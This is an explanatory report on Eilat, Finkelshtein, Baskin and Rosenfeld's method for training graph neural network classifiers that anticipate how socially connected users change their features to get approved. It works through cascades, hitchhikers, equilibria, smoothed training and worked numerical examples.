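# Strategic classification with graph neural networks: the method of Eilat, Finkelshtein, Baskin and Rosenfeld

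## How people adapt to a classifier, and what a graph changes

Strategic classification is the study of how to learn a classifier when the people being classified can spend money or effort to change their data and get a better result. A classifier here is a rule, learned from past cases, that sorts people into two groups, such as loan applicants to approve and those to refuse. People who know the rule have a reason to adjust whatever it takes into account, so a rule that worked well on old applications may work badly on new ones.

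Most research on the problem treats each person separately. In *Strategic Classification with Graph Neural Networks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, Itay Eilat, Ben Finkelshtein, Chaim Baskin and Nir Rosenfeld of the Technion in Israel asked what happens when the classifier also uses people's social connections, so that one person's change can change other people's results. These connections carry information that helps the system (the lender, school or platform that runs the classifier), but its users can exploit them too. They also asked whether the graph of connections helps the system or its users more.

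### The standard model

Most later work, including this paper, builds on a model from *Strategic Classification* by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015). In their opening example, a school might want to use the number of books in a child's household to decide admissions, because it correlates strongly with success at school. But books are cheap, and parents who learn that the number counts can buy books nobody reads. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is a weak defence, because rules leak, outsiders can often work them out from past decisions, and regulators sometimes require disclosure.

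The model is a game with two moves. First the system publishes a classifier h, which assigns +1 (positive) or −1 (negative) to every possible list of features x. Then each user, who knows h and knows the cost c(x, x′) of changing x into x′, picks the x′ that maximises

h(x′) − c(x, x′).

The system, by contrast, is meant to predict the user's true label y correctly after the change. The change does not affect y, just as unread books do not make someone a better student.

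A user who already has a +1 stays put. A user with a −1 looks for the lowest-cost x′ that would earn a +1. Crossing the decision boundary raises the prediction from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so the user moves only if the cost is less than 2. No user moves just part of the way, because getting closer to the boundary without crossing it gains nothing. Eilat and colleagues mostly measure cost as the straight-line distance between x and x′. At one unit of cost per unit of distance, no user will move further than 2. This limit is the maximal moving distance, d.

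### An example without a graph

Suppose a classifier judges people by a single number. Half of them are truly positive and half are truly negative. The numbers in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around +1 for the positive group and −1 for the negative group. If nobody changes their number, the best rule is a threshold at 0, which classifies about 84% of people correctly.

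When users can respond, with d = 2, everyone between −2 and 0 moves up to 0 and gets a positive prediction, so the threshold in effect drops to −2. Almost all the truly positive users are now classified as positive, but so are 84% of the truly negative ones, and accuracy falls to about 58%. Eilat and colleagues use the same two classes in their synthetic experiments and report the same drop in accuracy, roughly 26 percentage points, for a classifier that ignores the graph.

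Raising the threshold by d fixes this. With the line at 2, users between 0 and 2 move up to it, and users below 0 are too far away to reach it. The split between accepted and rejected users is back at 0, as it should be, and accuracy is back at 84%.

| | Threshold at 0 | Threshold at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if nobody moves | 84% | 58% |
| Truly positive users who pay to cross | 16% | 68% |
| Truly negative users who pay to cross | 68% | 16% |
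| Accuracy after users move | 58% | 84% |

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) point out in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* that the classifier itself causes the shift in the data. People bunch wherever the line is, whether at 0 or at 2. This breaks ordinary machine learning's assumption that new cases look like old ones, but it also gives the system some control over the data it will receive.

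Both figures are 84%, but truly positive users are worse off with the line at 2. About 68% of them have to change their features to get a positive prediction that the original rule would have given them without any change. The average cost of this change is 1, half of what acceptance is worth to them. Only 16% are accepted without changing anything.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) called this cost the social burden of a classifier. They defined it as the average cost a truly positive person would have to bear to get a positive prediction, whether or not that person would find it worthwhile. In the example, it rises from about 0.08 to about 1.08 when the threshold goes from 0 to 2. They proved that, for a broad class of costs, if a system does better against strategic users than it would by keeping its original threshold, the social burden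 goes up. They also found that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. They illustrate it with American credit scoring, where creditworthy people open credit lines just to raise their scores. Most of this literature reports accuracy, which does not measure the burden or who bears it.

### Adding a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them, called edges. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) gives molecules, transport networks and social networks as examples. Here each node is a user and each edge is a social link.

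A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that predicts a node's label from the node's own features and those of the nodes connected to it. It uses message passing, which *Graph Neural Networks* (2018), a review of the field, treats as the defining mechanism. At each step, every node combines its neighbours' current numbers with its own. After one step a node's numbers reflect its direct neighbours, and after K steps they reflect every node within K links. This helps prediction when connected people tend to share a label. A truly positive user with a low number may still have mostly high-scoring friends, and the average is then a better guide than the user's own number. Similarly, the credit-scoring company Lenddo used applicants' social connections because many applicants had no credible financial records.

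Standard GNNs put a non-linear transformation after each averaging step. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, suspected that most of the benefit came from the averaging, so they took the transformations out. On benchmark citation and social networks the stripped-down model was about as accurate as the full one and much faster to train. They called it Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), and it is the model that Eilat and colleagues use. It has two parts. The first computes an embedding for each user i, a weighted sum of that user's features and the neighbours' features:

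φ_i = w̃_ii x_i + Σ_{j≠i} w̃_ji x_j

The second is an ordinary linear classifier applied to the embedding:

ŷ_i = sign(θ·φ_i + b)

Here θ holds one coefficient per feature, b is a constant that sets the threshold, and ŷ_i is the prediction. Only θ and b are learned in training, since the graph determines the weights w̃.

The own weight, w̃_ii, is the weight on a user's own features. In the scheme of Wu and colleagues with K = 1, a user with n connections has an own weight of 1/(n + 1), which is a half with one connection and a quarter with three. A neighbour with m connections gets a weight of 1/√((n + 1)(m + 1)), so neighbours with many connections count for less than those with few. If everyone has three connections, a user's embedding is the average of their own features and their three neighbours' features. The weights need not add up to 1, but when they do, the neighbours' share is 1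 − w̃_ii, which Eilat and colleagues call α, the reliance on the graph.

A small example shows why user i now has to consider other people. Suppose there is one feature and the threshold is 0. Ann is at −1 and Ben is at −1.8. Ann's embedding is the average of her feature and Ben's, while Ben's is just his own feature (links in this setting can be one-way). Ann's embedding is therefore −1.4. Because only half of any change she makes reaches her embedding, she would have to move 2.8 to get to 0, which is too far to be worthwhile. Without the graph, she would have to move only 1. But Ben finds it worthwhile to move 1.8 and cross on his own. Once he is at 0, Ann's embedding is −0.5, and she can reach the threshold by moving 1.

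So Ann's best choice depends on what Ben does. A well-placed neighbour can also help without moving. Someone at −3 is too far away to cross alone, but needs to move only 1 if half of their embedding comes from a friend at +2.

On a graph, the standard model's "best response" no longer has a clear meaning, because each user's best move depends on the moves others are making at the same time. Eilat and colleagues handle this by letting users react in rounds. The simple fix from the previous example, raising the threshold by 2, also stops working. It was right there because everybody had the same reach. Now a user whose own weight is one half can shift their embedding by only 1 when acting alone, but their neighbours may shift it further at no cost to that user.

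### What the model assumes

The model assumes that everyone knows the rule, the costs and the graph weights. This assumption is standard in the field, and Eilat and colleagues defend it by saying that it may roughly hold in some cases. Later models relax it. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) describes work in which users get noisy information about the classifier or copy one another. The graph version assumes users know more than the standard one does, because Ann needs Ben's features as well as the formula to work out a move. An applicant might plausibly learn how a lender scores people, but it is harder to find out what is in a friend's file.

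The system must not see the original features. If it did, changing them would be pointless, as Levanon and Rosenfeld note in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022).

The weights are fixed in advance and never negative, so a neighbour who moves towards the positive side either moves others the same way or leaves them where they were. The analysis of how responses spread depends heavily on this.

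The method assumes that users can change their features but not their connections. Lenders may find this the hardest assumption to accept, since dropping an unhelpful contact could be easier than improving one's own record. *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, by Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, models that response and finds that people who want better scores may form fewer ties and concentrate on partners who resemble them.

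Training and testing use different graphs, often two separate parts of a larger one. The classifier learns from one set of users, and a new set then responds to it, so θ and b have to work for users and links outside the training graph.

Finally, the classifier is linear. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, observe that nearly all work in the field uses linear classifiers. The choice is practical because, when the boundary is flat and cost is distance, a user's lowest-cost move across it is a straight line given by a short formula. This formula is useful because the theory offers less help with such costs. The efficient algorithm of Hardt and colleagues covers "separable" costs, roughly those in which each state has its own cost however the user reached it, and straight-line distance is not separable. For costs in general, they proved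 that even finding a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable (NP-hard).

### Why strategic users are not attackers

There is a separate literature on attacks against GNNs, in which an adversary alters nodes to cause errors. The mathematics looks similar, but the goals differ. In Levanon and Rosenfeld's notation, a strategic user wants h(x′) = 1, while an adversary wants h(x′) ≠ y. These goals are the same when the user's true label is negative, but opposite when it is positive, because the strategic user then tries to turn a wrong prediction into a correct one and the adversary tries to do the reverse.

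For any fixed classifier, then, a truly positive user who moves to get a positive classification improves accuracy, and only the moves of truly negative users reduce it. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) makes the same point for users who arrive one after another. In the table above, with the threshold at 0, truly positive movers add about 8 percentage points of accuracy and truly negative movers remove about 34. With the threshold at 2, truly positive movers add about 34 points and truly negative movers remove about 8. The threshold at 2 would give only 58% accuracy if nobody responded to it, but it reaches 84% because moving is worthwhile mostly for truly positive users, a gain that isn't available to a system facing a true adversary.

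Preparing a classifier for an adversary makes it less accurate when there is none. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured this loss on image classifiers. A network trained to withstand any attack classified 79.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 93.1% for a network with ordinary training. The size of the loss may not carry over to loan applicants, but the reason for it does: the defence covers changes that no self-interested person would want to make.

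## Predicting how connected users will respond

To train a classifier for strategic users, the system must first predict how they will respond to the published rule. The standard best-response formula can't predict this on a graph, because there it depends on other users' choices. If the link between Ann and Ben ran both ways, neither could work out a best response without first knowing the other's.

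### Responses in rounds

Eilat and colleagues replace the single best response with a series of rounds:

1. Everyone starts with their original features.
2. Each user looks at the features everyone had at the end of the previous round and assumes that nobody else will change.
3. Users with a negative prediction who find it worthwhile to cross on that assumption move just far enough to put their embedding on the threshold, which counts as positive. Everybody else stays put. All of this happens at the same time.
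4. The process repeats with the new features until nobody moves.

Each choice is a myopic best response, meaning the best change for a user who assumes that everyone else stays put. In symbols, user i picks the x′ that maximises

h(x′; x_−i) − c(x_i, x′) − κ_i

where x_i and x_−i are the user's own features and everyone else's at the end of the previous round, and κ_i is what the user has already spent. Since κ_i is the same for every x′, it doesn't affect the choice. It only keeps a running total of the costs.

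In the earlier example, Ben moves in round 1, Ann follows in round 2, and the process ends because nobody moves in round 3.

How much users can do for themselves depends on α, the reliance on the graph. When the weights add up to 1, a user's embedding is

φ_i = (1 − α_i) x_i + α_i x̄_i

where x̄_i is the weighted average of the neighbours' features. A user who changes their own feature by 1 shifts their embedding by only 1 − α. Someone willing to move at most d can therefore shift it by at most d(1 − α), which is the user's effective reach. With d = 2, the reach is 1.8 when α is 0.1, 1 when α is 0.5, and only 0.2 when α is 0.9.

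But if all the neighbours move by 1, the user's embedding shifts by α without any change to the user's own features. At α = 0.9, that shift of 0.9 is more than four times what the user could achieve alone. Relying heavily on the graph therefore gives neighbours more control over a user's result and leaves the user with less.

Neighbours who stay put can also hold a user back, as Ben at first does with Ann, and can even turn a positive prediction into a negative one. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a user's embedding is the average of the user's own value and one friend's. A user at +0.5 would get a positive prediction without the graph, but a friend at −1.5 lowers the embedding to −0.5, so the user has to move by 1 to reach the threshold.

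### Why each user moves at most once

Eilat and colleagues prove that this process always ends. No user moves more than once, so users can't keep undoing each other's work.

Only users with a negative prediction move, and they always move towards the positive side. A short formula, also used in training, gives the distance they move. Because the weights are never negative, another person's move can't lower a user's score. Once a user has moved, their prediction is positive and stays positive, so they have no reason to move again.

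Each user can move only once, and at least one moves in every round until movement stops, so the process ends within n rounds, where n is the number of users. It also follows that no user spends more than the prediction is worth to them.

The argument fails if weights can be negative. Suppose Ann's score is her own feature minus half of Ben's, his is his own minus half of hers, and both features start at −1. Both scores are then −0.5, so each user moves 0.5. But each move also lowers the other's score, which leaves both scores at −0.25. They then move 0.25, then 0.125, and so on forever, without either score reaching 0. Each user moves less than 1 in total, so cost doesn't stop them either. The model therefore does not cover a classifier that counts a contact's good record against an applicant, for instance because it ranks applicants relative to their friends.

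### Hitchhikers

Some users get a positive prediction without moving. Eilat and colleagues call them hitchhikers and give an example with a threshold of 0, d = 2 and three users, called Kim, Ian and Jo here.

- Kim is at −3, and her embedding is just her own feature.
- Jo is at −0.5. Two thirds of her embedding comes from her own feature and one third from Kim's, which puts it at −1.33.
- Ian is at −2.1. His embedding is 40% his own feature and 60% Jo's, which puts it at −1.14.

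Kim and Ian are both too far from the threshold to cross it themselves. Even if Ian moved the full distance of 2, his embedding would reach only −0.34. Jo can just cross by moving 2, from −0.5 to 1.5. Her feature has to go well past the threshold to offset Kim's. Once Jo is at 1.5, Ian's embedding is 0.4 × (−2.1) + 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.06, so he gets a positive prediction without changing his own feature.

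The example has a small flaw. Moving would cost Jo exactly 2, the same as her gain, so she is indifferent. Eilat and colleagues say in a footnote that indifferent users don't move, as in the model of Hardt and colleagues. Under that rule, Jo wouldn't move and Ian would remain negative. The formula they use for training, however, does let users move at a cost of exactly 2. Starting Jo at −0.45 fixes the example, because reaching 1.5 then costs her 1.95, and Ian still becomes positive at no cost.

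Anyone who checks for gaming by looking for altered records can miss hitchhiking. Ian's file contains nothing false or recently changed, yet his result depends entirely on how Jo changed hers.

### Cascades

One user's move can also make moving worthwhile for a second user, whose move does the same for a third, and so on down a line. Eilat and colleagues build a chain where this continues for as many rounds as there are users. Starting with user 1, the features repeat the pattern 2, −4, −4. Each user's embedding is the average of their own feature and those of the two users beside them, the threshold is 0, and nobody moves further than 3. The user before user 1 has feature −1 and already has a positive prediction, and the user after user 3 has feature 2.

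| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feature | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Distance needed in round 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Distance needed in round 2 | has moved | 3 | 6 |
| Distance needed in round 3 | has moved | has moved | 3 |
| Final feature | 5 | −1 | −1 |

User 1's embedding starts at (−1 + 2 − 4)/3 = −1. Only a third of any change user 1 makes reaches the embedding, so user 1 has to move 3. Users 2 and 3 both have embeddings of −2 and would have to move 6. When user 1 moves up by 3, user 2's embedding rises by 1, so user 2 now has to move only 3 instead of 6. User 2's move then does the same for user 3. In a longer chain, user 4 is now in the position user 1 was in at the start, and the pattern repeats.

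Eilat and colleagues give the cost as 1.5 per unit of distance, but if users will move at most 3 units for a gain of 2, the cost must be 2/3 per unit. At 1.5, nobody would move further than 1.33 units and the cascade would never start. Even at 2/3, the cascade depends on indifferent users moving, since each user's cost equals their gain. A cost of 0.65 per unit solves both problems, because moving 3 units then costs 1.95 and moving 6 costs 3.9.

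Suppose that all the users in the chain's repeating pattern are truly negative. Without the graph, the classifier wrongly accepts everyone at 2, so its accuracy is 66%. With the graph, every embedding is negative and accuracy is 100%, as long as nobody moves. Testing only on unaltered data would therefore favor using the graph. But when users respond, they all cross the decision boundary one after another, and accuracy falls to 0%.

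That 0% results from a badly placed threshold, though, and a small change prevents the cascade. If the system raises the threshold from 0 to 0.1, user 1 has to move 3.3, which is too far. User 1 stays put, so does everybody else, and accuracy remains at 100%. Eilat and colleagues argue more generally that blocking one user can prevent a series of wrong predictions, and may be worth doing even if the system misclassifies that user.

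Because a chain can be any length, the number of rounds can grow in proportion to the number of users, and most of the movement may come at the end. For example, 50 users at −2 could each take half of their embedding from the last user in a chain of 50 others. They would have to move a distance of 6 before the last chain user moves, but only 3 afterwards. Half the population would therefore stay still for 50 rounds and then move together. A system that simulated only the first few rounds would mispredict all 50 of these users. The real citation networks that Eilat and colleagues use to test their method settle much sooner, within 7 to 11 rounds.

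The number of rounds can exceed the graph's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two users farthest apart. Eilat and colleagues show this by closing the chain into a ring with an extra user at −8, who never moves. The ring's diameter is about half the number of users, but the user at −8 blocks the short way round, so the cascade has to go the long way. This takes about twice as many rounds as the diameter, so no bound of the form "diameter plus a constant" can hold.

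A further step, which they don't take, suggests that the diameter doesn't bound the number of rounds at all. Adding one user with a positive prediction, linked to everyone in the original chain with a tiny weight, puts all users within two links of each other. With the cost at 0.65, these weights are too small to change which users move in which round, so the cascade takes as many rounds as before.

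### What happens in a clique

In a clique, every user is linked to every other user. If all the weights are equal, all users have the same embedding, the average of the group, and each would have to move the same distance to bring that embedding to the threshold. Eilat and colleagues conclude that either everyone moves in the first round or nobody ever moves.

Cliques are a good test of the response model. Suppose three fully connected users are at −0.5, with equal weights, a threshold of 0 and d = 2 as the farthest move worth making. Their shared embedding is −0.5. Each user's move shifts the embedding by a third of that distance, so each calculates that they have to move 1.5 to reach the threshold. Since this is less than d, all three move to 1, a total distance of 4.5. A single user moving 1.5 would have been enough to get all three a positive prediction.

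Eilat and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their definitions imply that the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the game in which everyone chooses once, at the same time. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Here, with the other two at 1, any one of the three users could have stayed at −0.5 and still had an embedding of 0.5. The process stops anyway because the users have already spent the money and can't get it back by returning to where they started.

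The same thing happens in the chain. User 2 moves up to −1 only because user 1 moved, but after user 2's move, user 1 would have been on the threshold at its original feature value of 2.

In the clique of three, the model gets the predictions right but the costs wrong. This error affects any estimate of the social burden, and it can also affect predictions elsewhere in the graph. Suppose a fourth user at −2.8 takes half of their embedding from one of the three. This user can move far enough to cross the threshold if that friend has moved to 1, but not if the friend stayed at −0.5 while someone else moved.

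The model can also predict too little movement. If a positive prediction is worth 2, five fully connected users at −0.5 will each stay put, because crossing the threshold alone would mean moving 2.5. If they agreed to move 0.5 each, all five would get a positive prediction at a cost of 0.5 each. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, describe the same structure in a game where a group avoids a disaster only if enough members contribute. When everyone belongs to a single group, the equilibria are that nobody contributes (provided one person isn't enough) or that exactly the required number do. They note that real groups do not reach the better equilibrium spontaneously, which gives some support to the prediction that the five will stay put. Users who can coordinate, such as friends who discuss their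 loan applications and apply together, might reach it.

Still, the rounds have a practical advantage over an equilibrium because they give exactly one outcome for any starting point, and the system can simulate it. If there were several equilibria, the system would have to guess which one its users would settle on.

### Other ways in which users depend on each other

In the graph model, users depend on each other because the classifier uses one person's features to judge another. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) studies a classifier that judges each person only on their own features. Users are still connected in this model because one person's manipulation harms others, which economists call a negative externality. For example, a university may not notice if a few applicants falsely claim to be top of their class, but it may audit everyone's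 application if many do. A user's utility is the benefit from their own score, minus the cost of changing their features, minus the total harm from everyone else's changes.

Hossain and colleagues assume that users reach a Nash equilibrium, and they give conditions under which there is only one. The cost must grow with the square of the distance, any two users must harm each other equally, and the total harm must be a smooth, convex function of everyone's changes. The game then has a "potential", a function that rises or falls by exactly as much as the utility of any user who changes their choice alone. This potential has one peak, which is the only equilibrium, and standard optimisation methods can find it. Users in this model also benefit from every increase in their score, which helps make the equilibrium unique. In the graph model they gain nothing until they cross the threshold, which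 is why the five users above have two equilibria.

On a graph with non-negative weights, a neighbour's move never hurts a user, whereas in the model with externalities, other people's moves are at best harmless. In the audit version of that model, the harm to a user grows with both their own manipulation and other people's, so honest users lose nothing. In another version, people compete for the same resource, and honest users suffer too. For example, immigrants who pledge to settle in thinly populated areas to improve their applications push up housing costs there for everyone.

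This model is a better choice when the rule ignores other people's data but gaming becomes riskier or more expensive as more people do it. It also requires knowing how much users harm each other. Hossain and colleagues leave learning this from observed behaviour to later work.

Sommer, Hikri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets*, ask where the costs come from. When universities rely on test scores, students want preparation courses, and companies sell them. A change in the admissions rule changes demand for the courses and therefore their price. In this model, users affect each other only through prices. Once prices are known, each user responds independently, as in the standard model.

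Users buy whichever feature gives them the most score for their money, so a seller who charges more per point than the others sells nothing. Prices therefore end up proportional to the classifier's weights, and the remaining problem is to find the overall price level that brings in the most revenue. Suppose three users have a budget of 1 each and are 1, 2 and 3 points short of the threshold. At a price of 1 per point, only the closest user buys, and revenue is 1. At 1/2, two users buy, and revenue is 1.5. At 1/3, all three buy enough to cross the threshold, and revenue is 2, the most the sellers can earn.

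Raising the threshold doesn't help much in such a market. If the system raises it by 10 points, leaving the applicants 11, 12 and 13 points short, the most profitable price falls to 1/13 and all three still cross. Sommer and colleagues found that when users had equal budgets, more than 95% of those below the threshold crossed it in most of the cases they tried. In a simulation where a threshold could separate the two classes perfectly before the market formed, no threshold gave an accuracy above 55% afterwards. Accuracy recovered when the people the classifier was meant to accept had larger budgets, which raises a problem of fairness.

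The market model suits features that people buy from sellers who can change their prices when the rule changes. It assumes unlimited supply, a single seller for each feature, and sellers who avoid undercutting each other, so it fits a few large test-preparation companies better than a market with many competing sellers. A lender that scores applicants on their contacts needs the graph model, because its rule links the applicants. If those applicants also pay credit-repair firms that adjust their fees to demand, they affect each other through both the rule and the prices, and none of the three papers models both.

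## Training a classifier that anticipates the responses

Once the system can simulate the rounds of response, it can train on the features users end up with instead of the ones they start with. Eilat and colleagues build the simulation into the model, so every adjustment to the rule during training also changes how the simulated users react.

### The training objective

Ordinary training picks θ and b to predict labels well from the original features. Robust training picks them to minimise

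Σ_i L(y_i, h(x_i^h; x_−i^h))

where x_i^h and x_−i^h are the features of user i and of everyone else after all movement has stopped. L is the log-loss, a penalty that grows as a score gets further onto the wrong side of the threshold.

θ and b appear twice in this objective, because they determine where users move and also how the classifier judges them there. Levanon and Rosenfeld used the same objective for users without a graph. The hard part is the optimisation. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly adjusts θ and b in the direction that reduces the total penalty. It needs to know how the penalty responds to a tiny change in the rule, but a user's decision to move flips abruptly from no to yes. Levanon and Rosenfeld replaced that decision with a smooth approximation and ran a numerical solver for every user. Eilat and colleagues need no solver, because their model has a formula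 for the move.

### The cheapest crossing point

Suppose user i changes their features by δ. Only the own weight's share of the change reaches the embedding, so the score θ·φ_i + b rises by w̃_ii θ·δ. For a δ of a given length, the rise is greatest when δ points in the same direction as θ. The cheapest move is therefore some multiple kθ, and it has to cancel the user's negative score exactly:

w̃_ii k‖θ‖² = −(θ·φ_i + b)

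Solving for k gives the crossing point:

x_i′ = x_i − [(θ·φ_i + b) / (‖θ‖² w̃_ii)] θ

For example, suppose θ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and a user has an own weight of 0.5 and a score of −2.5. The fraction is −2.5/(25 × 0.5) = −0.2, so the user moves by 0.2 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), a distance of 1. At a cost of 1 per unit of distance, the move is worthwhile. With an own weight of 0.25 and the same score, the distance would be 2.

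The formula also works when some features are harder to change than others. If changing the second feature by one unit cost twice as much as changing the first by one unit, the lowest-cost move in the example would be about (1.15, 0.38), mostly a change in the first feature.

The own weight has to be positive, since otherwise users couldn't change their score by changing their own features. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) explains that SGC guarantees this by linking every node to itself before averaging. Eilat and colleagues write their weights in terms of the plain adjacency matrix, the table of who is linked to whom. Without self-links in that table, every own weight would be 0 when K = 1, so their method needs self-links too.

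### A smooth version of the decision to move

The formula gives a crossing point for every user, so it would move users who already have a positive score down to the threshold. Eilat and colleagues therefore apply it only to users with a negative score.

They then replace the strict limit on cost with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In training, a user covers only a fraction of the distance to the crossing point:

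fraction = σ((2 − cost)/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The temperature τ controls how gradual the switch is. As τ approaches 0, the fraction becomes 1 for any cost below 2 and 0 for any cost above it, which is the true rule. Eilat and colleagues use τ = 0.05. At a cost of 1, the simulated user makes almost the whole move. The simulated user makes about 73% of the move at 1.95 and about 27% at 2.05, whereas a real user would make the whole move at 1.95 and stay put at 2.05.

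The smoothing matters because a real user who crosses lands exactly on the threshold, with a score of 0, whatever θ and b are. A small change in the rule doesn't alter that user's own penalty, so the penalty contributes nothing to the gradient. With smoothing, the scores of simulated users near the cost limit are sensitive to the rule. With τ = 0.05 and one round, the score of a user at a cost of exactly 2 changes about ten times as fast as the score of someone who never moves. Training can therefore adjust the rule so that truly negative users can't reach the threshold and truly positive ones can. Halving τ would roughly double the effect and concentrate it on fewer users, which may be why very small values made training unstable. Eilat and colleagues chose 0.05 because it was the smallest value that avoided this instability.

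Landing exactly on the threshold also causes a numerical problem, because a rounding error can make a score of 0 slightly negative and change the prediction to −1. Eilat et al. fix this by moving users to a small positive score, called the tolerance, instead of 0. With a tolerance of 0.01, the user in the example moves 1.004 instead of 1. The tolerance affects how far users move, but the rule still moves only those whose scores are below 0, because users with scores between 0 and 0.01 already have a positive prediction and no reason to move.

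### Stacking the rounds

One pass through this calculation simulates one response round. To simulate several, Eilat and colleagues use the changed features as the input to the next pass, with the same θ and b. Each pass is a response layer, and T is the number of layers. The SGC classifier then takes the last layer's features as input. Every step is smooth, so gradient descent can account for the effect of θ and b on all the layers.

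A user's costs accumulate from one layer to the next. Since every move is along θ, the cost of earlier moves plus the cost of reaching the crossing point equals the straight-line distance from the original features to that point, so the model can compare that distance with the limit. For other kinds of cost, this shortcut can underestimate the total.

As a side effect of stacking layers, a simulated user who has moved only part of the way still has a negative score and moves again in the next layer. The table gives the share of the full move completed when the neighbours don't move and τ = 0.05.

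| Cost of crossing | Real user | 1 layer | 3 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 100% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| 2.05 | 0% | 27% | 61% | 96% |
| 2.20 | 0% | 2% | 5% | 17% |

Extra layers improve the approximation for users just inside the limit but worsen it for users just outside it. Eilat and colleagues warn that smoothing can make the simulation less accurate when T is too large. The approximation affects only training, because during testing they apply the true rule until no user moves.

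### How much to rely on the graph

Eilat et al. study the choice of α and T on artificial data. Each user has one feature, drawn from the two normal distributions in the first example of this report, and eight neighbours, five from the same class and three from the other. The user's own feature has weight 1 − α, and the neighbours share α equally. With one feature the classifier is a threshold, so they could try every possible threshold.

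When nobody games the classifier, accuracy is highest at an α of about 0.7. The average of the eight neighbours is a weaker signal than the user's own feature, centred on ±0.25 instead of ±1, but it is also less noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.35 instead of 1. The best combination puts two thirds of the weight on the neighbours and classifies 89% of users correctly, compared with 84% for the feature alone. Accuracy falls if the neighbours get more weight than that. If everyone has eight connections, SGC's standard weights give the user's own feature a weight of 1/9, or an α of 0.89, and accuracy is back at 84%. Using the default weights could therefore introduce the risks of a graph without improving accuracy.

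Gaming reverses the advantage for the naive classifier. Its accuracy under gaming is lowest at an α of about 0.75, close to the value that looked best on unaltered data. At α = 0.7 a user can shift their own embedding by only 0.6, so accuracy after one round is about 69%, still better than the 58% without a graph. Most of the loss in accuracy comes in later rounds, when truly negative users who have moved raise the embeddings of their neighbours, most of whom are also truly negative.

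Robust training removes this penalty. At α = 0.7, the best threshold under gaming is about 1.15, and accuracy reaches 0.91, slightly above the non-strategic benchmark of 0.89. Eilat and colleagues attribute the gain to some truly positive users crossing the threshold, which is too high for nearly all truly negative users. Each positive user who crosses makes crossing easier for their neighbours, who are mostly truly positive too. Over several rounds, this corrects some predictions that the benchmark gets wrong.

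The benchmark uses only direct neighbours, so it does not use all the information in the graph. A neighbour's decision to move depends on its own neighbours, so the rounds carry information from further away. A classifier that used neighbours' neighbours directly, with the best weights, would also reach about 0.91 on this data even if nobody moved. The robust classifier may owe its advantage to this extra information, which the system could have used without requiring anyone to move.

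The gain also depends on users responding as predicted. If nobody moved, a threshold of 1.15 would reject nearly everyone and accuracy would be about 52%. In *[Re] Strategic classification made practical*, Kolkman, Athmer and colleagues (2022) reproduced Levanon and Rosenfeld's experiments and added users who don't game the classifier. The linear models similarly lost accuracy, in proportion to the share of such users.

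A larger α also makes accuracy more sensitive to errors in the threshold, because averaging over neighbours brings the embeddings closer together. Before anyone moves, setting the threshold 0.3 too high lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point at α = 0 and by more than 8 at α = 0.9. The sampling error in an estimated threshold shrinks along with the spread of the embeddings, so the smaller spread alone doesn't justify Eilat and colleagues' suggestion that a larger α may require more training data. Errors from other sources, such as a wrong guess about how far users will move, don't shrink in this way.

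### How many rounds to simulate

Simulating too few rounds of responses can also lower accuracy. One layer is enough without a graph, because users don't depend on each other, but in a graph their responses can cascade over several rounds. At α = 0.9, training with T = 1 instead of T = 4 lowers accuracy by about 11%.

Too few layers always produce a threshold that is too low. At α = 0.7, one layer leads to a threshold of about 0.5. This looks like a good choice in the first round, because many truly positive users cross it and few truly negative ones do. But by the time movement stops, almost as many truly negative users have crossed it as truly positive ones.

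This suggests choosing T by adding layers until the learned threshold stops rising. Three layers were enough on the citation networks in the next section. α should be chosen by accuracy after simulated responses, because accuracy on unaltered data favours the values at which a naive classifier is most vulnerable to strategic responses.

### What training cannot recover

Even a perfectly trained classifier can do worse under gaming than the benchmark. Eilat and colleagues show this with three users in a row, where user 2 is linked to both of the others. User 1 is truly positive, and users 2 and 3 are truly negative with features of −1. Each embedding is the plain average of a user's own feature and those of the users next to them, and d = 2. When nobody moves, some threshold classifies all three correctly whether user 1's feature is 1 or 1.2. (The paper's text swaps these two values at the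 start of its two cases, but its calculations make clear which is which.)

Suppose user 1 is at 1. The system can accept user 1 only if the threshold is at most 1, because the move to cross a higher one would cost more than 2. But once user 1 has crossed, user 2 can also cross any threshold up to 1, and then user 3 can too. The system does best by setting the threshold above 1 and rejecting everyone, which classifies two of the three users correctly.

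If user 1 is at 1.2, user 1 can cross any threshold up to 1.1, while user 2's limit is still 1. With a threshold of 1.05, user 1 moves 1.9 and crosses, user 2 does not move because crossing would require moving 2.05, and all three predictions are correct. Eilat and colleagues use a threshold of 1.1, at which user 1's cost equals the gain. A threshold of 1.05 avoids this tie.

So a difference of 0.2 in one user's feature determines whether the system loses a third of its accuracy. The graph causes this loss. If the classifier judged the three users only on their own features, with user 1 at 1, a threshold of 2 would be perfect, because user 1 would move 1 to reach it, while the other two would need to move 3.

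### Why the classifier is linear

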